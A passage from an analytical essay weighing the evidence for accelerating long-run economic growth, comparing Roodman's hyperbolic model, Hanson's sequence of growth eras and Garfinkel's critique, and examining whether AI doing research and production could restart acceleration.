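| 230 million | 5000 BCE | 46-fold | 8-fold |

Growth was faster between 5000 BCE and year 1 than afterwards, whichever figure is right. All the evidence of acceleration in Christiano's comparison comes from 10,000 to 5000 BCE, when the atlas shows population growing only from 4 million to 5 million. The same period drove the result of Garfinkel's weighted regression. If Blaxter is right that there were about 40 million people in 5000 BCE, the slow period was instead 5000 BCE to year 1, with faster growth both before and after it.

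Garfinkel replied that a test should allow for noise, since one unusually fast period might be chance. Christiano answered that the relevant unit is a doubling of the economy, not a year. On De Long's figures without the adjustment for new goods, world output doubled a little over seven times between 10,000 BCE and 1500, and seven and a half times between 1500 and 2000. By this measure, the five modern centuries are as informative as the previous 11,500 years, and the bad data matter much less. He also noted that throwing out the figures for 1–1500 removes evidence against a smooth acceleration as well as evidence for it, because growth in those centuries was too slow to fit one.

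His point about doublings is reasonable for someone who already expects growth to speed up after a certain number of them, but it cannot show that growth sped up before 1500. On that narrower question, Garfinkel's argument is stronger, and Christiano provisionally accepted most of it.

### Keeping only what came after 1500

Even without the figures from before 1500, the acceleration is hard to dispute. The figures below come from De Long's tables and exclude the adjustment for new goods.

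| Period | World population, growth per year | World output, growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1500–1600 | 0.25% | 0.27% |
| 1600–1700 | 0.11% | 0.26% |
| 1700–1800 | 0.39% | 0.56% |
| 1800–1900 | 0.59% | 1.2% |
| 1900–1950 | 0.88% | 1.9% |

The output column before 1820 still depends on De Long's inference from population. The population column is rough too. Garfinkel notes that even in the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15%. But the trend is strong enough to hold despite large errors. Roodman's margin of error for 1500 is about ±31%. If the population in 1500 was higher than the atlas figure by that much, growth from 1500 to 1800 was about 0.16% a year, slower than in the table, and the later acceleration was larger.

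These centuries alone give a higher B than the full record. Population growth was about 3.5 times as fast in 1900–1950 as in 1500–1600, and the population was about 4.2 times as large, which makes B about 0.9. Using the average for 1500–1700 as the starting point makes it 1.1. Two-point comparisons like these are crude, but they show that the modern data produce a hyperbola even without the ancient data.

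Showing that the hyperbola is old requires the ancient data. Without them, the record contains one acceleration, which lasted about 450 years and ended in the twentieth century. Forecasters then can't say that growth has been speeding up since the beginning of farming and has merely paused, and critics can't say that a law that held for twelve thousand years stopped holding in 1960. A single acceleration that has ended might have been a one-off change, or it might be the kind of thing that happens again.

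In a note on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky considered what would happen to his argument if better data ruled out a long acceleration. He says that Roodman's projection would no longer hold and someone would have to make a new one. He expects that a replacement would still give a good chance of explosive growth this century, because the main alternative treats history as a few long eras, each growing much faster than the one before, and another era could follow. The case from economic theory, in which AI systems that can do research and produce goods lead to explosive growth, would still stand, but it would be "some amount weaker" because he had used the historical pattern to support it. He would also still reject the claim that explosive growth needs exceptional proof because it would break a constant trend, since the growth rate has changed before on either reading of history.

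Karnofsky is right that the theory doesn't depend on ancient population figures, but his replacement projection does. He takes it from Hanson, who used De Long's series and, for the earliest period, the 1984 estimate with the apparent arithmetic mistake. If those numbers are too unreliable to fit a curve to, they are also too unreliable to show when earlier eras began and how fast growth was in each.

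## Was past growth one smooth curve or a few jumps, and what do the last sixty years show?

The ancient data are too poor to decide between two descriptions of the past. In one, a single equation describes growth all along, and the farming and industrial revolutions were bumps on its curve. In the other, growth came in long eras, each with its own speed, and changed abruptly between them. If growth followed a single smooth curve, it should have kept accelerating over the last sixty years, and it did not. The lack of acceleration fits the second description, in which the growth rate stays steady until an era ends.

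### A curve with random shocks

Roodman started from the growth equation and added two terms:

growth rate of output = s × output^B + δ + random shock

The constant δ, normally negative, is the rate at which output would shrink if nobody replaced what wears out, dies or is forgotten. The shock stands for plagues, wars and inventions that arrive early or late. Because growth depends on the level of output, a shock that cuts output also slows later growth. In Roodman's example, an epidemic might delay the invention of the wheel by a thousand years. Kremer's method gave each observation a separate error and so ignored these lasting effects. Roodman instead used the mathematics of option pricing, in which a small random shock arrives at every instant.

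He then chose the constants that made each figure in the series as probable as possible, given the one before it. His preferred fit has a B of 0.55 and a median singularity date of 2047, give or take 16 years at 95% confidence. The data still end in 2019, although he posted the paper as a preprint in May 2026. Under the fitted equation, the chance that output never explodes, starting from its 2019 level, is about 1 in 10^69. That probability holds only if the equation is right, so it is no guide to how confident anyone should be about the future.

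To test whether this equation could plausibly have produced real history, Roodman used it to simulate 10,000 alternative histories starting in 10,000 BCE. They vary widely. In a sample of twenty, one explodes by 3000 BCE and others still haven't by 5000 CE. The real series stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations, so it looks like a typical run. This supports the equation, but less strongly than it seems to, because he had set the equation's constants using the same series.

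A stricter test uses only the data from before each date. Roodman fitted the equation to the figures up to 1700 and simulated the next 120 years many times. Actual output in 1820, $741 billion, was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even after he refitted the equation to include the earlier high figures. If the equation were right, each figure would be equally likely to fall at any percentile, regardless of the previous ones. The chance of three in a row above the 90th percentile, somewhere among the 14 dates he tested, would be about 1%.

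Growth was faster than the curve predicted during industrialisation but has been slower than predicted since 1913. The percentiles fall steadily from 1960, and the four from 1990 onwards are all low. A single jump from one growth rate to another would produce roughly this pattern.

The formal tests of fit give mixed results. The preferred version of the model, which uses one figure per decade after 1950, passes a standard test of whether the percentiles are evenly spread, but Roodman suspects that it passes only because there are so few data points. With a figure for every year, B drops to 0.43, and the model fails both that test and a test of whether successive surprises are independent. He prefers decades because yearly figures contain booms and slumps that reverse themselves, which could make growth look less responsive to size than it is.

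The equation does much worse with income per person. Roodman used France to represent the frontier, because estimates for the region go back to Roman times. The typical simulated paths for French and world income per person both reach infinity by 6600 BCE. Incomes hardly moved for thousands of years and then rose very quickly, a pattern that is hard to fit with one fixed exponent. The smooth curve therefore mainly describes population, which accounted for most growth in output before 1800. When the equation is fitted to population alone, the median date of the explosion is 2175, presumably because the data include the fall in fertility.

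Starting the series a million years ago causes a different problem, because the equation then gives early humans a 98% chance of never taking off. Roodman suggests that we may simply have been lucky, since only the descendants of a lucky species could be here to study its history. Or the model may leave out too much, including the arrival of language, which made it far easier to share ideas. The second explanation seems much more likely, and it is part of why he prefers to start in 10,000 BCE.

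The projected date of the singularity also moves later when recent data are added. When Roodman ends his series in 2000, the median date is 2031, which is 31 years ahead. When he extends it to 2019, the median date is 2047, still 28 years ahead. A simpler version of his curve, a straight line on a logarithmic plot, reaches $500 trillion in 2037. World output in 2026 is roughly $90 trillion in the same dollars, so it would have to grow by about 17% a year to reach that level on time.

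### Eras with their own speeds

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) describes the same history without making the growth rate depend on the economy's size. It adds together several quantities, each growing at its own constant rate from the beginning. A slow-growing quantity that starts large makes up most of the total for a long time, while a faster one is still too small to notice. Eventually the faster one overtakes it, and the growth rate of the whole economy rises to match. Scientific journals may be an example of a fast-growing quantity that started small. Their number has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the world economy took around a century to double.

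A sum of four exponentials fitted De Long's output series, with different figures for the earliest dates, to an average error of 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best-fitting hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. The comparison favors the exponentials because four of them have eight adjustable numbers, while a hyperbola has at most three. One of the four, with a doubling time of 58 years, also had no obvious meaning and seemed only to smooth the transition to industry.

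Hanson therefore preferred a version with three exponentials and a different way of combining them:

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the old economy and y the new one. If a is 1, the total is their sum. If a is large, the total is close to whichever is bigger, so the changeover is sudden. If a is close to 0, the changeover is very gradual. For the start of farming, the fitted value of a is 2.4, which makes sense because farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour. For the start of industry it is 0.094, perhaps because better farming freed workers for factories and factories made better farm tools.

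| Era | Doubling time | Largest part of the economy from | Doublings of output in the era | Speed-up on the era before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | 8.9 | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 7.6 | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | more than 9.2 | about 140 times |

Hanson measured the speed-up for hunting against the growth of the largest animal brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years. He then assumed that the next era would be faster by a similar factor. Dividing 6.3 years by each of the three speed-ups gives doubling times between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. He thought the change was likely within a century, and suggested it might come when computers could replace most human labour.

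His way of dating the change is the weakest part. If each era lasts for a similar number of output doublings, the industrial era should have ended in 1976 or 1996, both already past when he revised the paper in 2000. Another way of counting the doublings gave 2067, 2075 or 2120. These dates are based on only two earlier eras and the growth in brain size.

Hanson's estimate of the industrial era's speed also looks wrong. His doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of about 11.6% a year, and he explained the slower growth actually observed by saying that the changeover to the industrial era was only half complete. By his equation, growth in 2020 should have been about 5.6% a year and still rising, but it was about 3.5% a year over the 2010s. De Long's adjustment for new goods, which Hanson's series includes, would add less than a percentage point a year to that. If the industrial era doubles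 output about every 20 years, it is only about 45 times as fast as farming. The next era's doubling time would then be one to five months, which is still extremely fast growth.

Hanson tested the method by fitting his models to the data up to 1900 and predicting the twentieth century. The four-term version predicted that output would grow 35-fold, and in his series it grew 37-fold. His preferred three-term version predicted 22-fold growth. The four-term prediction is impressive, but the fourth term is unexplained.

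His hunting era has the weakest support, because it depends on the population estimate that seems to contain an arithmetic mistake. The corrected sum implies that about 10 million people lived 750,000 years ago, more than in 10,000 BCE. If that is right, the population did not grow steadily between those dates, as his hunting era assumes.

Hanson's model is more like Roodman's than it first appears because, as Roodman points out, a continuing sequence of ever-shorter exponential eras also ends in a singularity. Suppose the next era doubled output every two weeks and lasted for eight doublings, or about four months. Another speed-up of 150 times would cut the doubling time to a little over two hours, and the era after that would last less than a day. If the eras kept shortening at this rate, infinitely many of them would fit into a few months.

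### A ceiling on growth that rises now and then

Garfinkel finds Hanson's version the neatest alternative to a smooth curve but doubts that the past was that neat. He thinks it most likely that growth within each era was irregular, and that each era had a rough upper limit on how fast an economy could grow, with most societies well below it most of the time. In his view, the limit rose when something basic changed, such as when people began to farm or to get energy from coal instead of plants and muscles.

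Modern countries provide the best evidence for this. Their growth rates differ enormously, and population size explains little of the difference. Bad institutions can hold a country back for decades, and growth can surge once they change. China had long been the world's most populous country, but its long boom after 1979 followed a change of policy. Garfinkel suggests that premodern states were like today's worst performers with further handicaps, including no fossil fuels, no artificial fertiliser, hardly any education and little belief that material progress was possible.

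Christiano objected that a long list of handicaps is an argument for smooth growth. If seven different things were holding economies back, they would probably have disappeared at different times, and growth would have risen gradually. A sudden change needs either one cause, as in the switch from finding food to producing it, or some reason for many causes to act together.

Garfinkel answered that the causes were linked. His example was the economic historian Robert Allen's account of Britain, in which expanding trade raised wages, high wages made labour-saving machines worth inventing, and cheap coal made them worth running. Trade and manufacturing also encouraged people to learn to read and count, which helped invention continue. Garfinkel admitted that such stories are never wholly satisfying. They also come from the same historians' narratives that make the industrial revolution look like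 a break.

Whether past growth was smooth or came in jumps matters less for forecasts than it might seem. In his comments on Garfinkel's post, Roodman accepted that growth may have accelerated in episodes, and noted that his own equation has trouble with 1820. But he argued that past jumps do not make another jump less likely. Hanson, who first formalized the view that growth came in jumps, drew the most dramatic forecast of anyone from it. Roodman objected that nobody has written down a simple equation whose solutions jump in this way. The stepwise view only describes when growth sped up, while the smooth curve comes with a reason for it, which is that more output supports more people and more ideas.

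Garfinkel's version supports fewer predictions than Hanson's does. If each ceiling rose for its own reasons, we can't use the size of past jumps to predict the size of the next one, or the number of doublings between them to predict its date. We would know only that large changes have happened before, which is all that Davidson's ignorance story relies on.

### Three doublings without acceleration

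World output doubled about three times between 1965 and 2025. In the growth equation, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^B, which is 1.46 when B is 0.55. Three doublings multiply it by 1.46³, or about 3.1. Growth was about 5% a year in the mid-1960s, so by the equation it should now be nearly 16%, but it is about 3%.

The table compares the three doublings with what the equation predicts from a start at 5% in 1965.

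| Doubling | Predicted length | Actual length | Predicted growth at the end | Actual growth around then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 11 to 12 years | about 18 years, to 1983 | 7% | 3.1% |
| Second | 8 years | about 22 years, to 2005 | 11% | 3.7% |
| Third | 5 to 6 years | about 20 years, to 2025 | 16% | 2.8% |

On the predicted path, all three doublings would have been over by 1990 and output would have reached infinity in about 2001.

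The size of this miss depends on the starting point, because the postwar boom was unusually fast. Roodman's fitted curve underestimates growth during the boom and overestimates it after the later slowdown. At the level of output in 1965, it implies growth of about 2.3% a year, less than half the actual rate. At the 2019 level, it implies 6.5%, nearly twice the actual rate.

The equation fits better if the comparison starts after the boom. O'Neill (2020) calculated that world growth averaged 3.3% a year in the 1980s and 1990s and about 3.5% in the 2000s and 2010s. Output rose about 2.3-fold between 1990 and the mid-2010s, so with B at 0.55, growth should have risen from 3.3% to about 5.2%. The actual rise implies a B of about 0.07, while the fall in growth from 5% to 3% since 1965 implies a B of about −0.25. Either way, the recent record doesn't support a B of 0.55, and it is consistent with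 growth that no longer depends on the size of the economy.

Christiano, in *Hyperbolic growth*, looked at the same slowdown and still expected growth to accelerate. He listed how long each doubling of output had taken since the year 1, using De Long's figures without the adjustment for new goods. The doublings took 1,000 years, nearly 600, and then 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15, the last ending in 1975. The next took 20 years, and the one after that was taking even longer. He noted that growth had paused before, and that about half of history, measured in doublings, belongs to periods of rapid acceleration. So he thought the "smart money" was on acceleration returning, although he had little idea whether it would start in 2025, 2045 or 2075. In his illustration for the earliest date, output doubles in the ten years to 2035, which would need growth of about 7% a year.

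Christiano admitted that extending the longer trend is speculative, but he thought it less speculative than extending forty years of slow growth indefinitely, which he argued feels like common sense only because we have lived through it. That is a fair objection to treating 3% growth as a law. But it does not show that the longer trend is the better guide, because having lived through a trend is no reason to distrust it.

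A commenter on the post argued that the same history suggests the opposite, that growth has already peaked. World growth had fallen from around 6% in 1965 to about 3.5% at the time of the comment, while world output doubled three times. Growth had fallen by a similar amount since 1955, over four doublings. The commenter claimed that, apart from rare fluctuations, growth had always been higher after three doublings than before them, so this fall was unprecedented.

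The claim mostly holds up, although the 6% is the figure for an exceptionally good year. The closest precedent for such a lull in the standard series began around 500 BCE, when annual output growth fell from about 0.14% over the previous five centuries to about half that over the next 1,500 years. But output rose less than threefold in those 1,500 years, or about one and a half doublings, and the data are very poor. In Christiano's list, the doubling time stayed at 40 years from 1900 to 1940, for one doubling, and then halved. A lull of three doublings is longer than either of these.

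It is harder to conclude from this that the peak was permanent. The highest point in any series is followed by lower values, and much of this peak came from Europe and Japan rebuilding after the war and adopting American methods. O'Neill's figures by decade show growth levelling off after 1980 rather than continuing to decline. The reply also cited economists' long-range projections that growth will slow until 2050, but most such projections assume steady technical progress, so they could not have shown an acceleration. The argument is stronger against Roodman's equation, because on a hyperbolic curve the fastest growth should nearly always be recent, and the fastest growth was more than fifty years ago.

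### How much should sixty years count?

The last sixty years are about half a percent of the time since 10,000 BCE, so it seems odd to let them overturn a pattern from the other 99.5%. Roodman notes that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation such as the European Enlightenment, and allows that the present one may be "merely a century-scale pause". AI Impacts also thinks it is unclear whether to follow the long accelerating trend or the recent flat one.

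But someone who believes in the smooth curve can't dismiss the last sixty years as too short a period to matter. Growth in that model depends on output and not on time, so the evidence should be measured by how many times output has doubled. In Roodman's series it has doubled nearly 16 times since 10,000 BCE, and three of those doublings came after 1965. The recent record is therefore about a fifth of the evidence, and it is the best measured. Christiano counted the same way when he argued that the centuries since 1500 are as informative as everything before them, and he accepted that decades of stagnation should therefore raise our estimate of the chance of more stagnation.

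Roodman's equation includes shocks, so a run of bad luck could hold growth down for a while. In his tests, the recent figures are low but not impossible. Still, a change in how the economy grows is a more plausible explanation than three doublings of bad luck right after a century of good luck.

Falling fertility is such a change, and forecasters can use it to explain the failed prediction while still holding that size once drove growth. But its direct effect is small. World population growth has dropped by about one percentage point since the 1960s, whereas actual economic growth is about 13 points below what the equation predicts from 1965, and even in 2019 it was 3 points below Roodman's fitted curve. So most of the explanation has to come from the ideas that a larger population would have produced, and probably also from ideas getting harder to find.

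If fertility explains the miss, then output alone does not set the growth rate, and an equation that contains only output leaves out the most important variable. The curve may still be a decent summary of history up to the middle of the twentieth century, but its forecast of 2047 loses its basis, because that date depends on the relationship still holding.

The last sixty years are much weaker evidence against the stepwise picture. Hanson simulated a new era that first became noticeable in 2041, when growth was 6% higher than it would otherwise have been (3% growth, for instance, would become about 3.2%). One year earlier the difference was less than 0.4%. By 2047 the economy had grown by a larger factor than in the whole of the previous two million years. If transitions are that sudden, we should see steady growth beforehand whether or not another jump is coming. This also makes the stepwise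 picture very hard to test, because no amount of steady growth counts strongly against it.

By a crude calculation, the steady growth since 1965 slightly lowers the chance of another jump. Suppose jumps arrive at random, at some average rate per doubling of output. If farming and industry were the only two jumps in the nearly 16 doublings since 10,000 BCE, the rate is about one every eight doublings. At 3% growth, output will double about three more times by 2100, which gives roughly a 33% chance of another jump by then. Without the three doublings of steady growth since 1965, the estimate would have been 39%.

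So sixty years without acceleration should greatly reduce confidence in Roodman's curve, but lower the chance of another jump by only a few percentage points. The 33% estimate is very uncertain, though. The count of doublings begins shortly before farming, which makes jumps look common. Adding Hanson's hunting era, with about nine more doublings and no further jump, lowers the chance to a little over 20%. Slower growth would lower it further by leaving fewer doublings before 2100.

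The calculation also assumes that farming and industry resulted from one continuing process, though they may have had nothing in common, and that a third jump is possible. Roodman thinks the stepwise picture is quite plausible, but he puts significant weight on the possibility that there will be no more jumps.

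## Would AI workers restore the link from output to research?

Davidson accepts the critics' account of why growth stopped accelerating and uses it to argue that AI could start the acceleration again. Higher output no longer leads to more people, but it could again lead to more research if AI systems could do the work. A richer economy would buy more computers to run more AI researchers, whose ideas would raise output and help pay for still more computers.

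Davidson concludes that we should expect superexponential growth from this loop by default, because the old loop produced it. But the new loop would accelerate growth only if each improvement in technology brought enough extra AI research to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

### AI labour in the idea equation

In the idea equation, yearly progress depends on research effort (L) and on the existing level of technology (A):

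Ȧ = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

The exponent λ allows for duplicated research, and β for ideas getting harder to find. The philosopher Toby Ord explains how several recent models bring AI into this equation. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from the case in which AI does all the research, so that:

L = C × A

C is the computing power that goes into research. A is now the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research each unit of computing power gets done. This is narrower than the technology of the whole economy, which A stood for until now. Substituting for L gives:

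Ȧ = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If we write r for 1 + λ − β and divide both sides by A:

growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(r−1)

If computing power stays constant, this is the growth equation with a scale exponent B of r − 1. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, that is, if λ is larger than β.

When AI does the research, better software has two opposite effects. A 1% improvement gets 1% more research out of the same computers, which speeds up progress by λ%. It also makes further improvements harder to find, which slows progress by β%. When a fixed number of people do the research, only the second effect occurs.

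The table shows one case on each side of the line. In both, λ is 0.5, computing power stays constant, and software efficiency takes a year to double the first time.

| | β = 0.3 | β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| r | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Each doubling, compared with the one before | 13% shorter | 23% longer |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 6.5 years |
| Time for ten doublings | 5.8 years | 30 years |
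| What happens in the end | Reaches infinity after 7.7 years | Keeps slowing down |

If β is 0.3 and a fixed number of people do the research, each doubling of software efficiency takes 23% longer than the one before. Replacing those people with AI would make progress accelerate instead. If β is 0.8, progress would not accelerate even with AI doing the research, but software would still become about a thousand times more efficient in 30 years.

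Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, used the same idea in 1985. Computing speeds were then doubling about every two years. If AI did the research behind that progress, each doubling of speed would also double the researchers' speed. The next doubling would take one year, the one after that six months, and speed would become infinite after four years. This case has λ = 1, β = 0 and r = 2, so it assumes that ideas do not get harder to find.

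Ord points out that the equation describes an economy getting more AI labour, not more intelligent AI, and he calls the result a "labour explosion". He treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent. That is reasonable if the rest of the equation holds, but the equation also leaves out the time each round of improvement takes.

### Two definitions of r

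*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses the letter r differently. There, r is the number of times that output doubles when the total research put in so far doubles, which is λ / β in the symbols of the idea equation. If research effort grows by 10% a year and software efficiency by 12%, r is 1.2.

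Both definitions give a value above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, but away from 1 the values differ. In the accelerating example above, where λ is 0.5 and β is 0.3, Ord's r is 1.2 and Forethought's is 1.67. From here on, r means 1 + λ − β, and the returns ratio means λ / β.

The returns ratio is easier to measure because it requires only the growth rates of research effort and of progress, but it doesn't determine how quickly growth would accelerate. A ratio of 1.67 could also come from a λ of 1 and a β of 0.6. Then r would be 1.4, and each doubling would take 24% less time than the last, instead of 13% less.

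### What extra output would buy

In the software loop, better software lets the same computers do more research, which improves the software further. The loop needs no new purchases, so it would run even if output stayed flat. Kremer's farming economy had nothing quite like this. The nearest equivalent would be a population that stayed the same size but became cleverer with each invention.

Computing power is the true counterpart of population. A richer economy can buy more of it, just as a richer farming economy could feed more people. The strength of this spending loop depends on how much extra machinery an improvement in technology pays for. If machines account for a share α of output and the number of workers stays the same:

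output = A × K^α

K is the stock of machines, including computers. Over time K grows in proportion to output, which makes it proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). If α is one-third, technology that is 1% better eventually brings 1.5% more machines. When machines do all the research, growth accelerates if:

λ / (1 − α) > β

This condition comes from *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), a review of growth models by the economists Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek. They also note that Kremer's model has the same form, with people in place of machines. We can therefore use the condition to compare the old loop directly with its possible replacements. In the table, λ is 1 and A again stands for the technology of the whole economy.

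| Who does the work | Extra research effort from 1% better technology | Growth accelerates if β is below |
|---|---|---|
| People do everything, and land accounts for a third of output | 3% | 3 |
| People and machines share production and research, as they do today | 0.5% | 0.5 |
| Machines do all the research, and people still work in production | 1.5% | 1.5 |
| Machines do everything, and natural resources account for 5% of output | 20% | 20 |

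For the modern US economy, Bloom and his co-authors estimated a β of 3.1. At that value, AI that replaced only researchers would fall well short of what acceleration requires, but AI that also replaced production workers would easily meet the requirement. The loop would then be much stronger than the one between people and ideas ever was, because natural resources take a far smaller share of output today than land did in a farming economy. A forecast that relies on full automation therefore doesn't depend on the old loop having worked. Extra machines could accelerate growth even if ideas were always so hard to find that extra farmers could barely keep it steady.

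The 5% share is Trammell and Korinek's upper figure for natural resources today, and it could rise as machines multiply and materials become scarce. With β at 3.1, acceleration would stop once the share passed about 32%. Trammell and Korinek expect that if an economy automated both research and production soon, its growth would still accelerate for a substantial period first.

### Ten million virtual researchers

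Automating only research could still raise growth for a while. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, if a human brain performs about 10^15 computations a second and AI software became as capable and efficient as the brain. That is roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The stock of these chips had doubled about every ten months for six years.

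Suppose all the chips did research and their number kept doubling at that pace. If λ is 1 and β is 3.1, the idea equation implies that technology growth would rise from 1% a year to about 19% within five years. If λ and β are both halved, which leaves the returns ratio unchanged, growth would reach only about 6%. Economists cannot distinguish these two cases using data on the whole economy.

This would be a burst rather than a restored loop, because the chips would come from rising spending, not rising output. Information-processing equipment accounts for less than 2% of US output, so spending on it could keep growing for some years. After the burst, automated research would raise the long-run growth rate of technology only from about a third of the population growth rate to about half. Trammell and Korinek add that the burst could still have permanent effects, because faster research would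 lead sooner to machines that can do everything else.

### Machines that build machines

Davidson's argument from modern growth models needs no ancient history, only machines that can replace workers very effectively. Trammell and Korinek show what happens in the extreme case where machines can do any worker's job:

output = A × K + output of human workers

Here A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Once machines far outnumber people, human labor adds little to output, and output grows exponentially even if A never improves. If each machine produces half its own value every year and the owners reinvest 60% of that, the stock of machines grows by 30% a year, before wear and tear. If A also improves, the growth rate rises. But if A improves by 2% a year, the growth rate would take about 35 years to double, so most of the change would come from the initial jump in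 growth.

Natural resources weaken this result. If they account for 5% of output and technology improves at a constant rate, growth settles at 20 times the rate of technical progress. In the ordinary model, where machines account for a third of output, it settles at 1.5 times that rate. US total factor productivity has recently grown by about 0.5% a year, and at that pace the automated economy would grow by about 10% a year. Reaching Davidson's 30% threshold would take technical progress of 1.5% a year. Growth would rise once to a higher constant rate, and it would keep accelerating only if the machines also sped up research.

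A century of automation has not made growth any faster, which is the obvious objection to these models. Trammell and Korinek describe a model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones (2019) that explains why growth did not speed up. Output requires many different tasks, and doing more of one makes up only partly for doing less of another. As machines take over some tasks, people concentrate on the rest, and those remaining tasks limit output. With a plausible degree of substitution between tasks (an elasticity of 0.5), output per worker grows by 2% a year if machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year. We should therefore see steady growth in a partly automated economy. That would change when machines could do everything, or when automation ran so far ahead of the supply of machines that people went back to doing tasks that machines could also do.

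This is a good answer to the objection, but if the model predicts steady growth right up to full automation, the last century can't confirm that growth would accelerate afterwards. That prediction relies entirely on the assumption that machines will one day be able to do nearly everything.

Trammell and Korinek think that robots able to replace workers will probably become worth building even without a sudden breakthrough in AI. As an economy accumulates equipment, wages rise, and robots that were once too expensive become profitable. In their model, if equipment accounts for a third of output, this happens once the value of equipment per worker exceeds half the price of a robot that can replace one worker. For a robot costing $1 million, the threshold is $500,000 per worker. So long as somebody knows how to build such a robot at some price, economic growth eventually makes it profitable.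 But the model doesn't predict when, and a robot that costs $1 billion would not become profitable for a very long time.

### Linking software to everything else

The software loop and the spending loop would run at the same time, and progress in one technology would help research on others. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model this as a network of research sectors in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* Research or automation in one sector makes research in the others more productive, creating a technological feedback loop. Higher output also pays for more research, creating an economic one. In the model, growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas.

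In the technological loop, gains in different technologies add up. Suppose that AI does all the research on both software and chips, and that spending stays constant. The amount of AI research then depends on software efficiency multiplied by chip efficiency. If the returns ratio is 0.7 for software and 0.5 for chips, 10% more research makes software 7% better and chips 5% better. Together these gains allow about 12% more research. Growth accelerates because the two ratios add up to more than 1, though neither technology could have accelerated by itself.

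By the same arithmetic, a little automation outside software could matter a lot. If AI does 5% of the research on chips and people do the rest, 10% more AI labour raises research effort on chips by only about 0.5%. But Bloom and his co-authors' figures imply a ratio of about 5 for chips, so 0.5% more effort makes them about 2.5% better. Automating 5% of chip research therefore adds about 0.25 to the sum, which would raise it from a software ratio of 0.8 to about 1.05, just above the threshold of 1.

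In the 2026 paper, the economists calibrate a simple simulation to trends in AI progress. When AI does all software research and the other sectors automate by 5%, the simulation reaches a singularity within six years. They find that this result holds despite bottlenecks if tasks are automated fast enough.

The six-year figure assumes that AI already does all software research, so it can't be used to predict when explosive growth might begin. Calibrating to recent AI progress is also difficult, because researchers, computing power and data all grew quickly together, and the result depends on how much each contributed to that progress. The paper's most useful finding is that software does not have to pass the test alone, so the reply to the critics is harder to refute with evidence about software only.

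### How strong are the returns to software research?

Forethought's 2025 note gives the probability that progress would accelerate in each of three loops once AI does all the relevant work, leaving aside regulation and other human constraints.

| What AI improves | Estimated returns ratio | Chance that progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Software, including training methods | About 1, possibly slightly higher | About 50% |
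| Chip technology | About 4 | About 65% |
| Chip production, with robots building the factories | Above 1 | About 80% |
| Software and chip technology together | Sum of the two | About 75% |
| All three together | Sum of the three | About 90% |

Davidson and colleagues call the note rough and say that the chances would be lower if they included human constraints. The figures for chips also involve some guesswork. They start from a ratio of about 5 and lower it to 3, because research on chips needs more than thinking. They then double it to 6, because more computing power also allows people to train more capable models, and reduce it to 4 because the easiest discoveries have already been made. Their 65% chance is cautious for a ratio of 4 because they allow for the view of some experts that current chip technology is close to its physical limits.

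The estimate for chip production needs the least evidence. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so the ratio is 1 before anyone improves the design. Scarce materials could lower it below 1, but in the past innovation has more than made up for scarcity.

The software estimate matters most for forecasts of a sudden change, because new software doesn't need new factories. The estimate relies mainly on work by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Epoch compared growth in programs' efficiency, meaning how little computing power they need for a given result, with growth in research effort. The ratios were about 1.4 for training image-recognition systems, 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method for finding the best use of limited resources) and 3.5 for programs that solve logical problems.

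These ratios leave out better software's ability to do things that older software couldn't do at all, which would raise them, and the computing power that researchers need for experiments, which would lower them. After adjusting for both, Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) concludes that the loop could overcome diminishing returns, and gives a range of 0.5 to 2 after allowing for experiments.

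Values within this range lead to very different futures. As before, the table is calculated assuming that λ is 0.5 and that the first doubling takes a year, which is about how fast AI software has recently improved.

| Returns ratio | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 68% longer | Progress slows sharply |
| 1.2 | 6% shorter | Ten doublings in 7.8 years instead of ten |
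| 3.6 | 22% shorter | Infinite after 4.5 years |

At the central estimate, progress would accelerate so slowly that the change would be barely noticeable in the first few years. A large jump in the number of researchers when AI took over would matter much more than the acceleration after it. The central estimate may also be too high. Computing power grew quickly over the periods that Epoch studied, and if it caused some of the progress, the ratio overstates researchers' contribution. A 50% chance that the ratio exceeds 1 seems fair, because the estimate is so close to 1 and so poorly measured.

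To illustrate an accelerating loop, Davidson and colleagues list the doublings of the human population. It took 1,100 years to grow from 200 million to 400 million, but only 40 years to grow from 3.2 billion in 1960 to 6.4 billion in 2000. The list ends there, and the United Nations does not project another doubling this century. Davidson and colleagues say that every acceleration eventually ends, for example when it approaches a physical limit. But population growth slowed because people chose to have fewer children, and a loop that depends on investment also depends on people's choices.

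### If more researchers do not speed up growth

Every estimate so far assumes that extra research effort speeds up progress. The usual explanation for steady growth despite many more researchers is that ideas have become harder to find. Trammell and Korinek describe two other explanations, and both give less reason to expect that AI researchers would accelerate growth.

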